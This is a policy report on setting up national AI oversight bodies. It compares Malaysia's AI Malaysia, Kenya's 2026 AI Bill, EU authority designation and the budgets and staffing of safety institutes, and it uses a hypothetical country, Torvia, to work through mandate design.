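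Malaysia chose to turn its National AI Office into a company under the digital ministry. The cabinet approved the office on 28 August 2024, and the prime minister launched it on 12 December, according to the national news agency, Bernama. The office began within another state-backed body and became a permanent company, AI Malaysia Berhad, on 28 July 2026. Malaysia therefore had a working office in 15 weeks but took almost two years to make it permanent. AI Malaysia's *FAQ* says that the company will have more operational agility and attract specialised talent. Whether it does will depend on its pay rules and budget, as in Germany.

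AI Malaysia lists the Malaysian AI Safety Institute (MY-AISafe), which began at the same launch, as one of its six functions, although some announcements read as though the institute were a separate body. The government gave the company the role of national AI security institute, and MY-AISafe does the technical work within it. General cybersecurity remains with the National Cyber Security Agency, which enforces the country's cybersecurity law, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia plans to tighten regulation of AI tech*.

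MY-AISafe is supposed to give regulators technical help, according to GovInsider's *Malaysia sets up permanent corporation and safety institute*. The digital minister told parliament in October that its tasks also include safety benchmarks, risk assessment and a system for reporting incidents, according to the Singaporean newspaper Lianhe Zaobao's *马国拟明年初提呈AI法案 砂推介首款自研AI晶片* (2026). None of these tasks gives the company power to punish anyone. Malaysia plans to introduce its first AI law in early 2027, The Business Times' *Malaysia plans first AI law in 2027 as scrutiny intensifies* reported. Until parliament passes it, existing regulators have to enforce their own laws, with MY-AISafe advising them.

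### When the same body promotes and oversees AI

In most of these countries, a ministry or agency responsible for the oversight role also promotes AI or the digital industry. Canada's and Australia's institutes both belong to their industry ministries. India's institute is part of a programme that also subsidises computing power for start-ups. Germany made the Bundesnetzagentur an AI regulator through the AI Market Surveillance and Innovation Promotion Act, whose title includes both aims.

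Malaysia has put the promotion and oversight of AI closest together. MY-AISafe is part of AI Malaysia, a company that must deliver the national AI action plan. The company's main purpose is to speed up the adoption of AI, according to its *About NAIO*. The Rakyat Post's *Budget 2027* (2026) reported that the 2027 budget gives it nearly RM15 million for a safe and ethical AI ecosystem, with a target of 200,000 AI-skilled workers. If MY-AISafe found a serious fault in one of the plan's projects, it would be criticising work that its own company has to deliver. The digital minister has also said that AI Malaysia will look at how to enforce a forthcoming digital trust strategy, according to Malay Mail's *Govt to launch digital trust strategy, enforcement framework by year-end, says Gobind* (2026).

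The company is only a few months old, and there is no sign that it has suppressed a finding. But when money is short, the training target is likely to take priority over preventing accidents, because a director can count the workers trained each year but not the accidents prevented.

Governments faced the same conflict with nuclear power. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated it. Critics complained that the agency put promotion first, and in 1974 Congress passed a law to split it. The Convention on Nuclear Safety, an international treaty adopted in 1994, requires "an effective separation" between the regulator's functions and those of any body that promotes or uses nuclear energy. Japan joined the treaty but left its regulator inside the economy ministry, which promoted nuclear power. After the Fukushima accident of 2011, a Japanese parliamentary commission concluded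 that the industry had captured its regulators. Japan created a new regulator outside the economy ministry in 2012.

The lesson about incentives carries over to AI. Officials who answer for the growth of a technology have a reason to doubt bad news about it, and Japan's experience suggests that a separate office within the same ministry is not enough protection. The comparison is weaker in other respects:

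- A nuclear regulator licenses plants on its own territory and can shut them down. An AI institute in a country without frontier developers has no such power over the foreign laboratory, and most institutes cannot order local users to stop either.
- Countries that run nuclear plants can afford a regulator for them. A country that needs two AI specialists cannot sensibly put them in two separate agencies.
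- The state itself runs many of the AI systems that most need checking. An oversight body may be free of the AI industry and still be under pressure from a welfare ministry that wants its new system approved.

A small country should therefore copy the separation of functions, but it need not create a new agency. The simplest way is to choose a host that neither buys the systems under review nor has targets for AI adoption. If no such host exists, the overseers need protection within their host. Wählisch recommends stable funding, open research priorities and freedom to publish inconvenient findings. The overseers should also have a different manager from the staff who promote AI, and someone outside the host should review any system the host bought.

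### From a country's circumstances to a form

A government can choose a form in five steps. The staffing thresholds in the second step are rules of thumb.

1. Take the main risk from the inventory and ask what the role must be able to do about it. Errors in public services call for a right to inspect, so the candidates are an existing regulator and a statutory agency. Cyberattacks and unauthorised agents point to the cybersecurity agency. Sudden loss of foreign models is mainly a matter of contracts and fallback plans, which suits a unit in the ministry that controls procurement. If the government mainly needs to understand new models, a research body or technical institute is enough.

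2. Check the form against the country's size by counting the specialists it can realistically fill posts with. With fewer than about five, use an existing body even if the first step pointed to an agency. With five to twenty, a division of a regulator or an institute inside a research body is manageable. A separate agency or company starts to make sense above that, because its administrative staff no longer outnumber its specialists.

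3. Find out what the country's legal tradition allows. In many countries with a British-style system, a minister can set up an advisory unit without legislation and ask parliament for powers later. Many civil law countries need a statute or decree to create a separate public body, which makes an existing authority the faster choice. Independence varies too: Sweden's constitution prevents ministers from telling an agency how to decide an individual case, so an ordinary Swedish agency has protection that elsewhere might require a special statute. In a federal country, the states may control the hospitals or police, and the national body then needs their agreement.

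4. Look for conflicts of interest. Rule out a host that runs the main systems under review. If the host promotes AI, look for another one, or put the protections against that conflict in place before work starts.

5. Follow one imaginary finding from the person who makes it to the person who must act. Wählisch asks which authority in Germany could demand corrective action after the institute finds a serious threat. If nobody can answer that question for the chosen form, pair it with a body that has the power, and set a deadline for that body to respond.

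Torvia's highest priority is errors in welfare and hospital systems, so the first step points to a regulator or an agency, but two posts are too few for an agency. Suppose Torvia is a civil law country with an independent data protection authority that already inspects ministries. That authority is the best host because it does not run the welfare system, has no targets for AI adoption, and would survive an election. It can take on the reviews, while the emergency team handles the rest.

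Torvia then works through what would happen if someone found that a welfare model misses most of the families it should flag. The data protection authority can order changes to the way the ministry handles personal data, but it is unclear whether it can stop the ministry from using an inaccurate model. Torvia therefore needs an amendment that lets the authority demand error rates and suspend a system until the ministry fixes it.

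## Writing the mandate and getting it adopted

Before Torvia's data protection authority can suspend a faulty system, someone has to write a legal text granting that power and persuade the right people to adopt it. Kenya's Artificial Intelligence Bill of 2026, which would create an AI commissioner, has most of the clauses such a text needs, but a Senate committee advised against the bill.

### Ministerial decision, decree or statute

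A government can create an oversight role by ministerial decision, by decree or by statute. A *decree* is a rule that a government or head of state issues under existing powers, and a *statute* is a law that parliament passes. Constitutions differ on what a decree can do, so the table gives typical cases.

| Legal basis | Who adopts it | Usual time | What it can do | Main limit | Who can undo it |
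|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministerial decision | One minister | Days or weeks | Assign staff and tasks inside the ministry | Cannot bind companies or other ministries | The next minister |
| Decree | The government or head of state | Weeks or months | Bind all ministries; sometimes create a public body | Usually cannot create offences or new duties for companies | The next government |
| Statute | Parliament | Often a year or more | Create information powers, penalties and a protected term for the head | Opponents can delay or weaken it | Only parliament |

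A new leader can quickly undo a predecessor's executive act. In the United States, President Biden set out federal AI policy in an executive order in October 2023, and President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day in office. A statute is harder to repeal, although a hostile government can still leave an oversight office created by statute without funding or a head.

A government can also combine these routes. While parliament considers a bill, a minister can appoint staff to start on work that needs no legal powers, such as listing the AI systems that ministries use. Malaysia is doing roughly this. Temporary arrangements tend to last, so the decision to appoint the staff should set a date by which the minister must present a bill.

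The bill can amend an existing law instead of creating a new one. Kenya's ICT ministry leans toward this approach in a draft national policy that competes with the Senate's bill. *Kenya's AI governance framework continues to take shape* (Issaias and Khaoma) reports that the draft plans reforms across existing laws. Amendments are quicker to write and give opponents less to attack. But they leave each regulator overseeing only its own sector, so an AI agent that operates across several may have no regulator responsible for it.

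### Scope and duties

Senator Karen Nyamu's bill appeared on 19 February 2026, according to the Parliament of Kenya's *Bill Digest* (2026). The Kenyan law firm Oraro reproduces the bill's clauses and comments on them in *The Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026*.

With a clause on purpose and scope, staff know which problems are theirs and a court can decide whether they have overstepped. Without one, the office has to argue about its remit with every ministry that wants to avoid an inspection. Kenya's bill, by contrast, defines AI so broadly that it might cover a spreadsheet that ranks loan applicants. It defines AI as machine-based technology that uses machine learning, data processing, algorithms "or other methods" to infer outputs such as predictions or decisions.

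The bill then sorts AI systems into four classes:

- *Unacceptable risk* covers systems that pose severe threats. The bill bans them.
- *High risk* covers systems in critical sectors, including health care, education, agriculture, finance, security, employment and public administration.
- *Limited risk* covers systems with moderate risks.
- *Minimal risk* covers systems with negligible risks.

An app that predicts crop yields could count as high-risk just because it is used in agriculture, although another clause defines high-risk systems by the danger they pose. If it did, its provider would have to assess its risks and its effects on human rights before release, keep records for at least five years, and send the commissioner a compliance report every year.

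None of this would work on the day the law took effect, because the minister for ICT (the Cabinet Secretary) first has to issue regulations that define the classes. Until then, no system is clearly high-risk, and a minister who dislikes the law can block it by not issuing the regulations. A mandate should put a working definition in the law itself or give the minister a deadline.

A list of duties sets out what the office must do and gives parliament grounds to complain when it doesn't. The bill lists 16 functions, from auditing AI systems to promoting their responsible use and educating the public. It does not rank them, so an office with few staff may start with public education because it is uncontroversial. One of the commissioner's other duties, reviewing risk assessments for public-sector systems, is both firm and useful. Those reviews alone could keep a small office busy, since Kenya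 has 47 counties as well as its national ministries. But no clause requires anyone to report AI incidents, so the commissioner might first learn of one through the press.

### Powers and penalties

Without the legal power to obtain information, an oversight office sees only what companies and ministries choose to show it. Kenya's bill would let its commissioner enter premises on reasonable notice, inspect systems and data, demand records and summon witnesses. It would cover any business operating AI systems in Kenya, including multinationals, according to *Kenya* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Bowmans. But a demand for documents is hard to enforce against a company with no office in the country. The EU's AI Act addresses this by requiring many foreign providers to appoint a representative in the EU, which Kenya's bill does not do.

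The bill's heaviest penalty is a fine of up to 5 million shillings (a little under $40,000), two years in prison, or both. It applies to anyone who deploys a banned system, deploys a high-risk system without a risk assessment, or makes harmful fake images or recordings of a person without consent, among other offences. A lower maximum of 1 million shillings and six months in prison applies to failing to disclose, causing harm by breaching the commissioner's ethical guidelines, and obstructing the office. Directors who knew of an offence and did not take proper care to prevent it would also be guilty.

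If a law penalises obstruction less than skipping a risk assessment, a company that skipped its assessment would face a smaller penalty for hiding the evidence than for handing it over. Drafters can avoid this by making the penalty for obstruction at least as large as the penalty for the offence it conceals.

A fixed maximum fine also can't suit companies of every size. Five million shillings could close a start-up but would hardly affect a frontier developer. The AI Act sets its highest fine at €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small companies. Kenya could have answered one of the strongest complaints about the bill by copying that rule.

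Enforcement clauses need careful drafting because defence lawyers will read them closely. The bill lists its offences in clause 35, but its penalties apply to offences under section 34, which only requires public bodies to comply with the law. Someone probably added a clause late and forgot to renumber the rest. A court might overlook the mistake, but it could also cause the first prosecution to fail.

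Two other gaps would matter sooner. The commissioner can impose administrative fines only as the minister's regulations prescribe. The bill also lets the office issue orders but does not specify whether it can order someone to switch a system off, the power Torvia needs most.

### The head and the budget

If a mandate does not protect the head of the office from dismissal, a minister can often remove them for an unwelcome finding. Kenya's bill does much better. When the post falls vacant, the Public Service Commission, which recruits senior officials, must invite applications within seven days. It publishes the applicants' names, interviews the shortlisted candidates openly, and sends the president three names in order of merit. The president nominates one, and parliament must approve the nominee. The commissioner serves five years and can serve a second term, so one who wants to stay has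 a reason to please the president. A single longer term would remove that incentive.

The president can remove the commissioner only on the minister's recommendation and only for a serious breach of the law, gross misconduct, incapacity, incompetence or bankruptcy. Incompetence is too broad a ground, because a minister can allege it over almost any decision they dislike. The Public Service Commission investigates complaints and makes a recommendation, but the bill does not require the minister to follow it. Requiring a tribunal's finding or a vote in parliament before removal would protect the commissioner better.

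Oraro also points out that the bill does not provide for an acting head. The president and parliament have no deadline for filling the post, so the office could go months without anyone authorized to sign an order.

The budget clauses are weaker. The commissioner prepares the estimates at least three months before the financial year and submits them to the minister, who tables them in the National Assembly. The bill does not forbid the minister from changing them first. It also lets the office accept gifts and donations, with no exception for money from companies the office regulates. One budget clause refers to the "Data Commissioner", apparently a leftover from Kenya's data protection law. Better clauses would require the minister to forward the estimates unchanged, with any objections attached, and would ban gifts from regulated companies.

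### Publication, coordination and review

An office without a duty to publish can do good work that the public never sees, like Eticas's unpublished audit of the Latin American child-protection model. Under Kenya's bill, the commissioner would report to the minister within three months of the end of each financial year, and the minister would have to put the report before Parliament within 14 days, which would stop the minister from holding back an unfavorable report. The bill also provides for a public register of high-risk systems but does not require the office to publish its inspection findings.

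A confidentiality clause could prevent such publication, because it bans staff from disclosing any information they obtain under the law unless they have lawful authority. Oraro warns that so broad a ban might make it impossible to publish even the annual report, and proposes limiting it to confidential information. The law still needs a confidentiality clause, because companies would otherwise resist handing over security details. The simplest solution is to list what must stay secret, such as personal data, trade secrets and unfixed vulnerabilities, and let the office publish everything else.

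Kenya already has a data protection commissioner and agencies that fight cybercrime, and Oraro expects their work to overlap with the new office's. The bill lets the office cooperate with other bodies and delegate powers to other regulators. It also gives the data protection commissioner a representative on an advisory committee, which the AI commissioner chairs. But it does not specify who would lead the investigation if a bank's chatbot leaked customer records. The two commissioners might both investigate, or each might wait for the other. A mandate should name the lead authority for the most likely overlaps and require the others to share what they know.

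Finally, the bill requires a review of the law every three years, which gives parliament a regular chance to correct mistakes and drop duties that no longer make sense. But the minister runs the review, which is awkward for an office that should be independent of the minister, and there is no deadline for finishing it. Oraro suggests having independent experts evaluate the office every few years.

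### What happened to Kenya's bill

Kenya's Senate gave the AI bill its first reading on 2 April 2026 and sent it to its ICT committee, which took written comments until 5 May (Ngugi, *AI Bill Moves to Senate Committee as Public Input Window Opens*, 2026). On 21 July, before the committee had reported, the ICT ministry opened a two-week consultation on its own draft policy, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Kenya* (2026).

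The committee tabled its report on 7 October and advised the Senate not to proceed with the bill. Submissions had called it premature because Kenya had no finished national AI policy (Whitehead, *Kenyan Senate Committee Recommends Shelving AI Bill in Favour of National Policy*, 2026). According to Ngugi's *Senate Committee Rejects AI Bill, Sending It Back to the Drawing Board* (2026), the committee also thought the penalties too harsh and the compliance rules too heavy for a young industry. Ngugi's article mentions fines based on turnover and a separate AI Authority, but neither is in the bill.

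Local companies do have reason to worry about the cost. Ngugi describes Kenyan AI firms as start-ups with thin margins that adapt open-source tools for farming, health care, lending and education. *Kenya's AI Bill must encourage innovation, not suffocate it*, an opinion piece in the national newspaper The Standard, argues that the bill adopts the burdens of much richer economies along with the EU's ideas. But both complaints concern particular duties and penalties, which the Senate could have changed without abandoning the commissioner.

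A policy brief from Strathmore University in Nairobi, *Kenya's Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026* (Onyango, 2026), compares the bill with nine global standards and finds strong alignment. *Contextualising the AI Bill 2026 within Kenya's evolving AI governance ecosystem*, from the university's technology law centre, CIPIT, examines whether Kenyan AI is mature enough for binding law and whether the bill reflects risks seen in Kenya. The question about local risks is more useful to a legislator than the comparison with global standards, because a bill that borrows from foreign standards will score well against them whether or not it suits the country.

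The argument that policy must come first is not a strong one, because parliaments can legislate without a policy and waiting for one lets the ministry control the timetable. A policy can still help by settling which ministry leads and what the government wants, which it makes sense to know before creating an office. The ministry's draft goes well beyond AI, also covering blockchain, robotics and quantum computing if they meet two of four tests, such as rapid evolution or gaps in existing law, Khusoko reports. It also proposes a council instead of the bill's commissioner.

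The Senate listed the bill for second reading on 26 November, but no outcome had appeared by 1 December, according to Whitehead. Mzalendo's *The Artificial Intelligence Bill* (2026), a page on a parliamentary monitoring site, shows no recorded vote, but its data date from August. Because the bill concerns county governments, the National Assembly would also have to consider it before it could become law, as Bowmans' *Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026* explains.

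Kahawatungu's *Kenya Plans AI Law in 2027 as MPs Raise Concerns Over Misinformation* reported that the ministry told members of the National Assembly it would send its policy to Cabinet by December 2026 and start work on its own AI bill in January 2027. Kenya holds a general election in August 2027, and unfinished bills lapse with the old parliament. That leaves seven months to write and pass the bill, which is a short time, although a High Court deadline of 13 May 2027 may speed up the government's work.

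Pakistan had a similar experience. In September 2024 Senator Afnan Ullah Khan introduced a bill to create a five-member AI commission with its own fund, according to ProPakistani's *Senate Panel to Deliberate on Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill 2024* (2024). The committee neither passed nor rejected it, so it counted as withdrawn (Senate of Pakistan's *Bill Summary*). Individual legislators' bills seldom pass anywhere without the government's support, though these two cases alone can't establish that as a rule. It would help drafters to find a minister who will adopt their bill, even if the minister takes the credit.

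### When outside law requires the role

The AI Act requires every EU member state to name at least one *market surveillance authority*, which checks AI systems already on the market, and at least one *notifying authority*, which approves the bodies that certify high-risk systems. These authorities must be independent and have enough money, equipment and skilled staff. The Act also settles many matters that Kenya's drafters had to work out themselves, including risk classes, access to documents and maximum fines.

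Most of the 27 governments missed the 2 August 2025 deadline for designating their authorities. Denmark's law took effect that day, Italy passed its law in September, Finland's took effect in January 2026, and Germany's followed later that year. Totals depend on whether one counts authorities that have been announced but not yet empowered. A government may announce an authority months before a law gives it any powers, so a country can be listed as compliant while its authority still cannot open an investigation.

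The 2026 amendments took effect in July and postponed the Act's main duties for high-risk systems, some to December 2027 and others to August 2028. They did not remove the duty to designate authorities. The delay gives national authorities more time to hire and train staff, though finance ministries could also cite it as a reason to postpone funding them.

A duty under EU law makes it hard for a government to abandon AI oversight, because the European Commission can take a member state to court, but it does not make the government act quickly or spend enough. Countries that want to join the EU will have to adopt the same law, so they can prepare an authority in advance. For others, the nearest equivalent is the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, which is also open to countries outside Europe. It requires each party to have an oversight mechanism that works independently and has the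 necessary powers, expertise and resources. Ratifying it makes the oversight role harder for a later government to abolish, but the convention has no enforcement comparable to the EU's.

### Why governments hold back

Rival ministries are often the first obstacle, because a new office takes staff, money and attention from existing bodies, which usually get to comment on the draft. In Kenya, the bill would have created a commissioner outside the ICT ministry's direct control, while the ministry's draft proposed a council. The ministry may sincerely prefer its own design, but whatever its motive, the committee's advice left it in charge of the next attempt. A drafter can reduce this kind of resistance by giving powers to existing bodies or by offering the most likely opponent a defined part in the work.

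Governments also fear that rules will drive investment away. This fear influenced the Kenyan committee, and concern about competitiveness helped persuade the EU to delay its own rules. Evidence that a small oversight office deters investors is much harder to find. Kenya's bill never took effect, so its critics' predictions were never tested. The fear is more plausible for a law that imposes costs on every small developer than for an office that only checks the systems the state uses.

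Larger states can use trade to put pressure on smaller ones. In June 2025 President Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its digital services tax, which would have fallen mainly on American companies, and Canada dropped the tax two days later. That August he threatened tariffs on countries whose digital taxes or rules he said discriminated against American technology firms. These cases concern digital policy in general and do not prove that Washington would punish a country for appointing an AI commissioner, but a trade ministry could cite them as a strong argument against fining a foreign developer. A mandate to inspect hospitals and welfare offices is much less likely to provoke a dispute.

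Public demand is the hardest obstacle to judge. In a 2025 survey of 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, 70 percent of respondents said AI needed regulation. But people who agree with a survey question may never raise the subject with their representative. Kahawatungu reported that when Kenyan legislators questioned the ICT ministry, they asked about lost jobs, the survival of indigenous languages and fake images of politicians before the election. Voters and legislators seem to care more about particular harms than about which office deals with them, so a proposal should begin with the harm.

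### Working with a government that is not interested

In *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren’t interested*, Jess Whittlestone of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, sets out three approaches for advocates in this position. The first is to raise political interest by making better arguments to decision-makers or the public. The second is to accept the current level of interest and propose measures that reduce AI risk while also serving another goal the government already has. The third is to prepare proposals for when interest rises, for instance after a serious incident.

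She reports no results for any of them, and nobody appears to have tested them systematically. Her example suggests the first is fragile. Little more than a year after the Bletchley summit, the American vice president said at the follow-up summit in Paris that he had not come to talk about safety.

The second approach has somewhat better support. Whittlestone suggests that a unit that tracks AI capabilities can help a government spot economic opportunities and foreign threats, and that preparing for AI-assisted cyberattacks is worthwhile whatever one thinks of extreme risks. Britain's institute kept its funding after it put security first, but it gave up work on bias, so advocates who take this approach can lose part of what they wanted. Whittlestone also insists that the shared benefit must be real, because a minister who discovers it was a pretext will not trust the next proposal.

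Preparing a draft law before a crisis has the best historical support, though the evidence comes from medicine. Senator Estes Kefauver introduced a bill to tighten American drug regulation in 1961, and opponents weakened it in committee. In July 1962 the public learned how narrowly the United States had avoided approving thalidomide, a sedative that had caused severe birth defects abroad. Congress passed a much stronger law that October. In AI, Australia changed course after its health statistics website was breached. But a crisis may never come, or it may produce a hurried law about the wrong problem, so a draft should go through legal review before anyone needs it. Kenya's bill could still serve as such a draft if someone corrected it.

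Torvia can use the second approach. Its finance minister has little interest in AI but dislikes paying for software that does not work, and an authority that checks error rates would help with that. The minister responsible for cybersecurity can give the emergency team its new duties by decision. The data protection authority needs a statute, but a short amendment is enough because it already has a head, inspectors and an appeals procedure:

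1. The authority may review any automated system that a public body uses to rank, score or flag people.
2. The public body must supply error rates, test results and its contract with the supplier within 20 working days. It may not sign a contract that prevents this.
3. If errors are likely to cause serious harm, the authority may order the body to suspend the system. The order must say how staff will do the work in the meantime, and the body may appeal to a court.
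4. The public body must answer each finding within 30 days, and the authority must publish both within another 30. It may withhold only personal data, trade secrets and unfixed vulnerabilities.
5. The authority must pass any sign of a cyberattack or an unauthorised agent to the emergency team within one day, and the emergency team then leads.
6. The minister must forward the authority's budget request to parliament unchanged, with any objections attached.
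7. The national audit office must review these powers after three years and report to parliament within six months.

The second provision lets Torvia get information about a foreign supplier's system without enforcing an order abroad. If the supplier refuses to share its error rates, the ministry cannot legally buy the system. The amendment creates no new criminal offence and places no direct duty on private companies, so start-ups and foreign governments have little reason to oppose it. The welfare ministry still might oppose it, and the finance minister's support will matter most in that case.

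## Budgeting and staffing the role

Torvia's finance minister will want to know what the two new posts will cost before backing them. The budgets of other countries' institutes are only a rough guide, because governments announce them for different periods and often include them in larger totals.

### What existing institutes cost

The table converts published figures to yearly amounts. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* gives £120 million as $161 million, or about $1.34 to the pound. The other conversions use similarly rounded rates. A dash means no reliable separate figure is available.

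| Institute | Funding and its basis | Per year | In US dollars | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Annual budget, as of September 2026 | £66 million | $89 million | More than 100 technical staff |
| United States | Appropriation for fiscal year 2026 | $10 million | $10 million | — (34 more posts requested for 2027) |
| Canada | C$50 million over five years, from 2024 | C$10 million | $7 million | — |
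| Australia | A$29.9 million over four years (provisional) | A$7.5 million | $5 million | — |
| Singapore | S$50 million for the host centre, 2022 | — | — | — |
| South Korea | Part of a state laboratory's budget | — | — | About 30 planned in 2024 |
| Japan | Part of a government agency's budget | — | — | About 30 in late 2025 |
| India | About 200 million rupees over five years for safe and trusted AI, 2024 | 40 million rupees | $0.5 million | Spread across partner institutions |

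The British figures come from a Bloomberg opinion column in Mint, so they are less reliable than official accounts. According to the same column, the institute got £240 million in 2025, which fits £66 million a year only if the money covers three or four years. HM Treasury announced a further £120 million in October 2026 for testing, research and technical standards. This would raise the yearly budget by about 60 percent if spread over three years, or about 36 percent over five.

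The American centre is part of NIST, the national standards agency, and sources give at least four figures for its budget. Congress allowed it "up to" $10 million for 2026, according to text quoted by Federal Budget IQ. The lawmakers' letter in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026) describes this as part of $55 million for all of NIST's AI research. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* puts the centre's existing base at $11 million and requests another $16 million, for a total of $27 million. A June presentation by NIST (2026) gives the requested total as $28 million. Congress can change either request, but FedScoop (2026) reported that the White House science adviser told a House committee in January that the centre could use more resources.

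The same request would cut NIST's total funding by more than half, mostly by ending one-off projects that Congress had chosen. If its host organization shrinks, an oversight unit can keep its own budget and still lose shared lawyers, recruiters and IT support.

Canada has announced two separate sums of C$50 million. The first is the initial five-year budget of the Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute, as described in the Government of Canada's *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024). The Government of Canada's *Question Period Note* traces that money to the 2024 federal budget. The national AI strategy of June 2026 promised another C$50 million, according to BetaKit's *National AI institutes get funding and talent boost from AI strategy*. Digital Watch's *Canada expands AI strategy with safety measures* explains that the new money is for an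 expansion that includes technical research and model evaluations. The Prime Minister of Canada (2026) also described an expansion.

In December the Canadian AI minister added C$2 million for cyber defence research, days after an apparent attack on federal systems that affected at least 4,600 people and organisations, according to Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026). An incident can prompt a government to spend more, but the money tends to be for one subject and may not pay for permanent staff.

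The Australian figure needs confirming because the four-year period comes from *Kate Conroy appointed inaugural general manager of Australian AI Safety Institute* (2026), a commentary on an unofficial website. The four Asian institutes belong to larger organisations, which makes their budgets hard to isolate. Singapore's S$50 million, for example, paid for research on digital trust in general and came two years before the centre became the country's AI safety institute. In India, the share for safe and trusted AI was about 0.2 percent of the budget the cabinet approved for the IndiaAI Mission.

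### What the money buys

NIST's request is unusually detailed, so it can show other governments where an institute's money goes. It would create 34 posts, including five AI research scientists, five evaluation scientists, two specialists in cyberattack and three administrative staff. NIST assumes that a quarter of the posts' working time will go unfilled in the first year, so pay and benefits take $5.1 million of the $16 million, a little under a third. If every post were filled all year, they would take about 42 percent. The non-staff money goes mainly to research contracts ($3.0 million), other outside services ($2.1 million), communications and utilities ($1.9 million) and equipment ($1.8 million). Travel gets only $95,000.

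In return, NIST expects to publish eight evaluation reports on frontier models in 2027 instead of four, and twelve a year from 2029 instead of five. These targets don't measure whether anyone acts on the reports, but they give a sense of scale, since an established centre with an $11 million base plans to publish about one every three months.

### A strategy without a budget line

A government can also announce an expensive strategy without giving it a budget line. Kenya launched a national AI strategy in March 2025 with an estimated cost of about 152 billion shillings (roughly $1.2 billion) over five years. Capital FM reported in August 2026 that the 2026/27 budget contained no dedicated allocation for it. Ministries may still be paying for parts of the strategy from their ordinary digital budgets, but without a budget line, parliament cannot easily see how much the government spends on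 it or notice when the spending stops.

The strategy covers infrastructure, data, research and talent as well as governance, and oversight needs only a small part of the funding. A government that works out the cost of oversight separately can start it without waiting for the data centres. Before launching anything, officials should know which budget line will pay the first salary, and in which month.

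### The jobs in a small unit

Most small units need five kinds of work, though not necessarily five people. The weeks described here are illustrative.

The *head* decides which systems to review, signs requests for information and takes the findings to whoever must act on them. In a normal week, the head might spend two days on current reviews, one on meetings with ministries, and the rest on staff, money and the minister's questions about the news. An existing division head can do the job part-time, but a consultant should not hold it, because the head has to answer to parliament for the results.

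A *technical evaluator* spends most of the week working with data and software. They might calculate a welfare model's error rates on Monday, spend the next three days finding out why the rates are worse for one region, and write up the result on Friday for people who do not program. They also have to judge which tests to trust. *Position* (Reuel, Soder and colleagues, 2024) found that policies often relied on technical methods that did not exist or were unreliable, including evaluations for many kinds of risk. The methods have developed since then, but an evaluator still cannot just buy a finished test and accept its result. A university or company can run specialised tests if someone on the permanent staff can recognise bad work.

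The *policy lawyer* drafts information requests, reads suppliers' contracts, and works out what the unit may publish. When a ministry objects to a finding, the lawyer prepares the reply. Two or three days a week may be enough, so the host's legal department can often supply the lawyer, but it should not if it also defends the system under review.

An *incident and security liaison* reads reports of faults and attacks, checks them with the emergency team, and keeps an up-to-date list of contacts at developers and public services. In quiet weeks they run exercises. The emergency team can lend someone for this job, preferably someone who already has security clearance.

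The *international liaison* reads what foreign institutes publish, joins their calls and prepares briefings for the country's diplomats. This is the easiest job to share with the foreign ministry or combine with another post, since it takes less than two days in most weeks.

Torvia's two posts should therefore go to a technical evaluator and a lawyer who can also manage reviews. The data protection authority already has a head, the emergency team already handles incidents, and a diplomat can attend the meetings abroad.

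EU law gives some idea of what a full regulator needs. The AI Act requires each national authority to have permanent staff who understand AI, data, cybersecurity, fundamental rights, health and safety risks, and the relevant standards. When the European Commission proposed the Act in 2021, it estimated that enforcement would take 1 to 25 full-time staff per member state. That range is too wide to settle a budget dispute, and it predates the rules on general-purpose models. Governments must also report to the Commission every two years on whether their authorities have enough money and staff. The first reports could not have revealed much about actual shortages because they were due in August 2025, when most governments had not yet designated their authorities.

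### Why the posts are hard to fill

Pay is the most obvious obstacle. NIST budgets $143,913 or $169,279 a year for each of its new technical specialists, while frontier developers often advertise salaries above $300,000. Britain's institute has offered technical staff between £65,000 and £145,000, including an allowance on top of the ordinary salary. Many of its recruits still took a pay cut, according to Mint.

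They may have accepted lower pay partly because the job has other attractions. The AI Security Institute's careers page lists privileged access to leading models, priority use of public supercomputers and opportunities to publish research. Most countries cannot offer the first two, but they can offer work on systems that affect people the recruit knows, the freedom to publish, and a job that does not require emigrating. It is unclear how many candidates would give up a large salary for those things, so a government should not budget as if all of them would.

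Even rich countries lose people they have paid to develop. In a July 2025 letter, CIFAR and Canada's three national AI institutes warned the government that foreign employers were making generous offers to holders of publicly funded research chairs. Some had already left for the developer xAI and for universities in Switzerland and the United States, according to Castanet's *Experts warn Canada risks losing top researchers*. The institutes also warned that researchers look for jobs nine to twelve months ahead, so a late budget decision can lose someone before the money runs out. The signatories were asking for C$186 million, so they had a reason to stress the danger, but the departures they listed did happen.

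Nationality rules can exclude much of a small pool of candidates. Britain's institute can hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical jobs, but its non-technical staff must meet the civil service's nationality requirements. A small country could use a similar exception to recruit foreign residents, or emigrants who have given up their citizenship. Security clearance takes months, and a good candidate may take another job while waiting. The simplest remedy is to require clearance only for posts that handle classified material, since work such as reviewing a hospital's software seldom calls for it.

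Some specialists will leave for industry anyway, taking knowledge of how the unit tests systems and where the weak points are. A ban of several years on working for any AI company would do more to deter applicants than to protect the state. A short ban on joining a company the person has just reviewed is easier to justify. The unit can also limit the damage by having two people learn every test and storing the code and notes where their successors can find them.

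### What governments have tried

Special pay bands have the clearest record of attracting technical staff. Britain's institute built up a technical staff of more than 100 in about three years, with recruits from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, while the EU's AI Office struggled to fill senior safety posts in its first months. Pay doesn't explain the whole difference, because the British institute also had a head start and early access to models. Its hiring process probably helped too, and any government can copy it at almost no cost. Technical candidates send a CV and a short statement, take a coding test and have two to four interviews, without the rigid answer formats common in civil service recruitment.

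University posts let a country keep researchers whom it could not attract into a ministry. In May 2026, Canada put C$24 million into appointing or renewing 42 research chairs (CIFAR, 2026), an average of about C$570,000 each. The programme grew from 126 chairs at the time of the warning letter to 143, and the June strategy promised roughly 70 more appointments. The government filled posts, but it is unclear from these figures how many researchers would have left without the money. Professors also choose their own subjects, so a regulator that wants their help should pay for a fixed number of days and agree in advance who may publish the results.

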